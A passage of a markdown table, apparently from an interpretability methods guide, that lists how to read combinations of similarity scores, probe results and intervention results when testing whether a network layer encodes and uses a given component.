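| High | High | Yes | Yes | The layer encodes the component and the network uses it. The two networks also arrange the inputs alike beyond the label. |
| High | High | Yes | No | The component is present, but there is no evidence that later layers use it. |
| High | High | No | No | The networks share something else, such as a shortcut, size or the other component. |
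| High | Low | Yes | Yes | The label probably produced the raw score. The component is present and used, but has little variance or a different arrangement. |
| High | Low | Yes | No | The label probably produced the raw score. The component is present, with no evidence of use. |
| High | Low | No | No | The label is probably all that the layers share, as with L0 and C1. |
| Low | High | Yes | Yes | Label variance in one network probably lowered the raw score. The component is present and used. |
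| Low | High | Yes | No | The component is present, as with L1 and C0, but an earlier layer may already have used it. |
| Low | High | No | No | The networks share something other than the label and this component. |
| Low | Low | Yes | Yes | The component is present and used, in a form or at a scale unlike the component-supervised network's. |
| Low | Low | Yes | No | The component is present in a different form or at a different scale, with no evidence of use. |
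| Low | Low | No | No | There is no evidence of the component in this layer. Earlier layers may still encode it. |
| Either | Either | No | Yes | The code may be nonlinear, or the intervention may have worked through a correlated feature or an abnormal pathway. Repeat both tests before concluding anything. |
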